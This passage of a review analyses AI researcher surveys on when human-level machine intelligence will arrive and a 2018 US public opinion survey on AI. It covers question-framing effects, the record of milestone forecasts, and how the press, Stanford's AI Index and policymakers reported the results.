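Forty-nine members of the recontacted group answered the same question in both years. The date by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.1). It came from the 22 people with the fixed-years question, whose median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the 27 with the fixed-probabilities question, the median date for a 50% chance went from 47 years away to 40, which is nearly the same calendar year. These results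 are too weak to show that researchers had come to expect HLMI later.

The version of the question made a large difference in the main sample too. Fixed-probabilities questions gave timelines about 43% shorter than fixed-years questions. Zhang and colleagues report 57%, but they misread their regression coefficient of −0.570, which applies to the logarithm of the number of years. Their figure of 49% for researchers with first degrees from Asia has the same problem, and should be just under 40%.

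Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing these results to note that none remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This matters less than it seems for the effect of question format, which also appeared in 2016 and in both later AI Impacts surveys.

### Good or bad for humanity

The median probability that researchers gave an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of HLMI was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019, and 5% again in 2022 and 2023. The 2% is weak evidence of a change in researchers' views. Between 2016 and 2019, the average probability fell less than the median, from 9% to 7%, and the overall expected effect, on a scale from −2 to +2, did not change significantly (0.52 to 0.59, p = 0.08).

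The 0.52 also confirms that the researchers' score of 0.08 in Zhang and Dafoe's report on the public survey was too low.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 NeurIPS and ICML authors in the summer of 2022, and 738 responded (17%). For the next survey, in October 2023, it added four publication venues and offered everyone $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses.

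AI Impacts compares its results with those of 2016 but treats much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable because, it says, Zhang and colleagues "reworded or altered many questions, including the definitions of HLMI", when wording was already known to have large effects. This objection is fair for the main HLMI forecast and the milestones. The 2019 and 2022 forecasts of 2060 match by coincidence, since they come from different definitions and methods. The objection doesn't apply to the recontacted group's HLMI forecasts, which used the 2016 wording.

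The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The venues added in 2023 don't seem to explain the shift, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in that year's sample answered much like everyone else. The question format doesn't explain it either, because even the fixed-years respondents, who always give later dates, put the 50% chance 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

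In *FAQ*, a defence of the method published in October 2025, Grace (2025) dates a fourth survey to 2024 and promises results soon. AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026.

### Criticisms and replies

Much of the criticism of these surveys concerns framing, and the best evidence for it comes from the surveys' own results. In 2016, some respondents forecast when machines could do every task, and others when machines could do every occupation. The 50% dates were 45 and 122 years away, respectively. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the second date should be little or no later than the first. In 2023 the gap was still about 70 years, and the date for HLMI was 34 years away with the fixed-years framing but 17 with the fixed-probabilities framing.

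Grace and colleagues accept that effects this large cast doubt on the accuracy of any single figure. In response, they assign the two formats at random and weight them equally. This keeps the comparison between years fair, but the date itself could still be wrong because no one knows which format is more accurate. They also exclude the occupations question from the headline HLMI date, which would be much later if they included it.

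Another criticism is that people with strong views on AI may be more likely to respond. The invitations to all three of Grace's surveys were therefore vague about the subject. The 2016 team also compared respondents with nonrespondents, as Zhang and colleagues later did. The 2016 respondents had fewer citations and less time in the field, but neither trait predicted when someone expected HLMI.

Interest in the subject is harder to check, and two tables in the 2023 paper conflict. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. The other gives both groups a median of 5%, but if the 71% is right, the first group's median must be above 10%. On a question about extinction, the medians were 9% for the first group and 5% for the second.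 If people who have thought more about the subject are also more likely to respond, the estimates of risk are probably somewhat too high.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. In reply, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* points out that long-run progress in many technologies has been quite regular, even though single breakthroughs are unpredictable, and that the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical individual's. Grace and colleagues make a more modest case in the 2023 paper, describing researchers' forecasts as educated guesses to be used alongside hardware trends and the views of skilled forecasters. That is easier to defend, because averaging doesn't remove errors that most researchers share, such as underestimating the pace of progress.

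### How the milestone forecasts have done

Some milestones now have a result to compare with the forecasts. The table shows the year in which each forecast reached 50%.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast (feasible) | 2019 forecast (achieved and public) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2022 | Not yet by June 2022 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2033 | 2024 | March 2020 |
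| Find a serious flaw in widely used software | Not included | 2024 | October 2024 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2031 | 2028 | By 2022 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2059 | 2030 | November 2025 |

Google's AI agent Big Sleep found the software flaw in SQLite, a very common database program, almost exactly when forecast. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best human score was 90. The 2019 forecast had given this a 25% chance by the middle of 2026, so the result was early but not astonishing. It was astonishing by the 2016 forecast, which didn't reach 25% until 2043.

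Forecasts for research mathematics were much later. In 2019 the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2044 AI would routinely and autonomously choose and prove theorems worthy of top journals. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years.

Five milestones are not a fair test of the whole list, and well-known successes are easier to find than failures that got little attention. Zhang and colleagues checked more systematically at the start of 2022. The 2019 forecasts implied that between one and two milestones would have happened by then, and one had. The 2016 forecasts implied about four, and two had happened.

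Even a good record on milestones would be little help in deciding whose HLMI date to trust. In the 2019 data, researchers who expected the milestones early were no more likely than others to expect HLMI early. Similarly, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people in a later survey who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as those who expected it later.

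## How the media, the AI Index and policymakers have used the results

When Zhang and Dafoe published the results of the 2018 public survey in January 2019, Bloomberg, Vox, Axios and MIT Technology Review covered them, according to the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The best-known result, from the chapter *General attitudes toward AI* in Zhang and Dafoe's report, is that 41% of respondents somewhat or strongly supported the development of AI, while 22% opposed it, 28% did neither and 10% didn't know.

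### Press coverage

Axios' *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence* (2019) opened with the 41% who supported developing AI and then wrote that this "leaves a lot of other people opposing it". It did not mention that 22% were opposed. Most of the roughly 60% who didn't support developing AI were neutral or had no opinion.

Axios also said that the opponents included many women, low-wage earners and people without a college education. Support was lower in these groups (for example, 35% among women and 33% in households earning under $30,000), but people who don't support AI may be indifferent rather than opposed. Axios added that the people least supportive of AI are the most likely to be hurt by it. GovAI's chapter offers this only as one possible explanation for their lower support, based on OECD estimates of whose jobs are easiest to automate.

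MIT Technology Review covered the results in *Americans want to regulate AI but don’t trust anyone to do it* (Hao, 2019). According to the line under the headline, the public thinks AI "is likely to cause more harm than good". The survey question was actually about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which did not exist, and 34% of respondents expected harm while 27% expected good. The article correctly refers to HLMI, so the line would mislead mainly people who read only the top. GovAI's chapter on these questions, *High-level machine intelligence*, also shows that 31% supported developing HLMI and 27% opposed it, so some people must have expected harm without opposing the technology.

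"Regulate" is also stronger than the survey's wording. Respondents had agreed that AI and robots "require careful management", but the statement didn't specify who should manage them, so someone who wanted companies to do it without government involvement could have agreed. On trust, Hao was right that no organisation had the confidence of more than 50% of respondents, but half did have confidence in university researchers.

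Both articles quoted Dafoe's warning that developing AI without broad public agreement could cause a political backlash. That is a reasonable worry, but the survey offers little direct support for the idea that distrust leads to opposition. In their conference paper, Zhang and Dafoe found that trust in the organisations that develop and manage AI did not predict support for developing it, contrary to earlier research on other new technologies.

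Other coverage focused on trust. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *US military trusted more than Google, Facebook to develop AI* (2019) put the military first, with 49% expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in it. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) put university researchers first, with 50%. The margins of error are nearly four points, so this difference doesn't show which of the two the public trusts more. The Inquirer's headline is accurate, since Statista, a data portal, lists Google at 39% and Facebook at 18%.

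Of the two, Campus Technology described the survey more carefully. It gave both the 41% and 22% figures and explained how YouGov matched respondents to the population, though it wrongly listed religion and political affiliation among the traits used.

Statista also reported on the survey's list of global risks, ranking AI above a failure to address climate change in severity but not in likelihood. The average severity ratings in the Center for the Governance of AI's appendix were nearly equal, at 2.29 for AI and 2.25 for climate failure on a scale from 0 to 4, and Zhang and Dafoe treated them as tied. They did find a clear difference in likelihood, with respondents giving harmful consequences of AI a 45% chance within ten years and climate failure a 56% chance.

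AI Impacts reports the main finding properly in a single line of its list of opinion polls, giving 41% support and 22% opposition "after reading a short explanation". The quoted phrase matters because the explanation included five mostly benign uses of AI.

### Zhang's own account

On 25 January 2019, Zhang discussed the results on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. She gave both headline figures and said that different definitions of HLMI might explain some of the gap between the public's and researchers' forecasts.

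Zhang also said that Americans trust universities and the military more than other institutions on most subjects, so respondents may have been rating the military in general, with little thought of AI. The Inquirer had linked Facebook's low rating to its recent scandals, but Zhang said that pilot surveys had found the same distrust before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. That scandal can't fully explain the distrust, though she thought earlier news about manipulation on Facebook during the 2016 election might have contributed.

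Zhang questioned the impression, common in the news, that the people who worry about AI mostly have technical backgrounds. Respondents with computer science or engineering degrees tended to rate the governance challenges as less important than other respondents did. But only 195 respondents had such degrees, and an interviewer pointed out that the 735 with programming experience seemed more concerned. Zhang said she didn't have a very good explanation for the difference.

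The podcast is less reliable than the written report on two points. Zhang said that 15% of respondents expected HLMI to be extremely bad, but the published figure is 12%. She also said that people who supported both military investment and cooperation with China "don't seem to understand that there's a trade-off", but the survey had not asked them whether they saw one. When the interviewer suggested that they might simply be hopeful, Zhang replied that this needed further investigation.

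### The AI Index and AI100

Stanford University's AI Index collects data about AI each year, and many people use it for figures on public opinion. The "Public Perception" chapter of its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, published eleven months after Zhang and Dafoe's report, cites no opinion surveys. It reports how often central banks, legislatures, companies and news outlets mentioned AI, and how often people searched for it. Of news articles about AI, 17.7% also mentioned jobs, 2.4% mentioned bias and about 1% mentioned killer robots. These figures measure attention, not opinion, since an article that mentions jobs may predict that AI will create or destroy them, and readers may disagree with either prediction.

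The public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses surveys from 2024 to 2026, which suits a chapter about current opinion, and does not include Zhang's. Like Zhang and her colleagues, it compares the public with people who present or publish at AI conferences. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 73% of AI experts but only 23% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. Pew surveyed only experts living in the United States, so nationality can't explain the gap, though it might in most of Zhang's comparisons.

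The chapter also compares public and expert forecasts from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Where the two groups disagreed about AI capabilities, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. In 2018, the public had expected HLMI decades earlier than researchers did. But the panel's questions are mostly about specific quantities, such as the share of work hours that generative AI will assist, and people may be cautious about those while still expecting human-level machines soon. The chapter's highlights give the share of American work hours that experts expect AI to assist by 2030 as 80%, but the main text gives it as 18%, which fits the reported gap of about eight points from the public's 10%.

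"Zhang et al., 2021" can mean either Baobao Zhang's paper on researchers' views of governance or *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*. A different team, led by Daniel Zhang, produced the report (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021).

Another Stanford project, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), does cite the 2018 public survey. In one sentence of its 2021 report, under *How has public sentiment towards AI evolved*, a panel of 17 experts wrote that positive attitudes were more common among people who are "wealthy, educated, male, or have experience with technology". The panel, which included Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the 2019 researcher survey, took these words from a heading in Zhang and Dafoe's report. The sentence is accurate for AI in general, but the pattern for education differs for HLMI. According to GovAI's chapter, among people with the same level of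 support for AI, those with four-year degrees were less favourable to HLMI and those aged 73 or older were more favourable.

### Policymakers

The European Commission's Futurium platform lists Zhang and Dafoe's report in its library, with an extract from the introduction. The listing is not evidence that any official relied on the report.

In *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Zhang uses past conflicts over technology to argue that policymakers should follow public opinion. Voters in Austria and Italy rejected nuclear power in referendums, and in 2020, after student protests, British officials abandoned an algorithm that predicted exam grades. These cases show that the public can change policy, but the general finding that 41% of people supported developing AI would have been little help in predicting a protest about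 one algorithm.

Zhang has since helped to survey policymakers themselves. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that support for regulating AI among local officials rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. ChatGPT's release between the two waves is an obvious possible cause. The results describe officials' own views and don't show whether they pay attention to public opinion.

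### Reuse in research

Zhang's handbook chapter uses the 2018 results to show, among other things, that people associate AI with machines they can talk to and that support rises with income. But it also criticises the kind of question that produced the 41% figure. Zhang writes that a "central flaw" of much opinion research is asking about AI without saying how or where people will use it.

Public acceptance of facial recognition depends on who uses it and why. Zhang cites a 2019 survey by Smith in which 59% of American adults accepted its use by police to assess threats in public spaces, but only 15% accepted its use by advertisers to track responses to ads. A single question about support for facial recognition would have hidden that difference, and AI has far more uses than facial recognition.

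Zhang and her colleagues have also repeated one of the 2018 questions. *Preliminary Survey Results*, by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, reports that 91% of more than 13,000 people surveyed in eleven countries agreed that AI "requires careful management", and that agreement in the United States has increased by 8% since 2018. However, almost everyone with an opinion already agreed in 2018, so the whole increase could have come from people who answered "don't know" then and have since come to agree. The size of the increase also depends on the baseline, since agreement in 2018 was two points higher for the version of the question about AI alone than for all three versions together.

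In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, GovAI's overview of the field, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) thank Zhang and other researchers for permission to use their data or figures. They also draw on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. They warn that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing, and list a lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's main gaps. Some of the same researchers wrote *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They say that people in the US and UK are, overall, more concerned than optimistic about AI's impact.

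### How the 41% has aged

Comparing the 41% with a recent poll doesn't show whether Americans have become more or less supportive of AI, because different questions can produce very different results. GovAI's chapter cites a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which 51% supported continuing AI research and 31% opposed it, and a 2018 report by Northeastern University and Gallup in which 77% expected AI to have a positive effect on people's lives and 23% a negative one. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time. The two answers in the Gallup poll also add up to 100%, so no one was counted as neutral.

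The recent American polls in Stanford HAI's 2026 chapter also use different questions. They include a 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google, a 2025 survey of all 50 states by the Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50), and Pew's 2024 survey of 5,410 adults.

| Poll | What it asked Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Support or oppose developing AI | 41% support, 22% oppose |
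| Pew, 2024 | Effect of AI on the number of jobs over 20 years | 64% fewer, 5% more |
| CHIP50, 2025 | Whether federal regulation of AI will go too far or not far enough | 41% not far enough, 27% too far |
| Ipsos and Google, 2026 | Which matters more: advances in fields such as science and medicine, or protecting industries through regulation | 53% advances, 44% protection |

The 41% in the CHIP50 poll is a coincidence, and it does not measure opposition to AI, because a person can support developing a technology and still want stricter rules for it. College graduates were among the strongest supporters of developing AI in 2018. In 2025, 46% of them said that regulation would not go far enough, compared with 34% of people with a high school education or less.

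The Ipsos and Google result looks more favourable to AI than the 2018 one, but its respondents had to weigh scientific and medical advances against protecting industries. Few people oppose medical advances, and none of the answers let respondents express worries about surveillance or weapons.

The closest comparison is on jobs, because Zhang and Dafoe also asked some respondents about a 20-year period. In 2018, 22% of that group agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, while 5% of people in Pew's survey expected more jobs. Much of that difference could come from the question format. Zhang and Dafoe asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, while Pew let them answer that AI would make little difference, and 14% did. The samples also differ, since only Pew recruits its panel at random.

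Even an exact repeat of the 2018 question would now reach a better-informed public. The share of American adults who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. For some respondents in 2018, the survey's short introduction may have been most of what they knew about AI. Respondents today would also have their own experience of chatbots, so a change in the result could reflect a different idea of what AI is as well as a different opinion of it.
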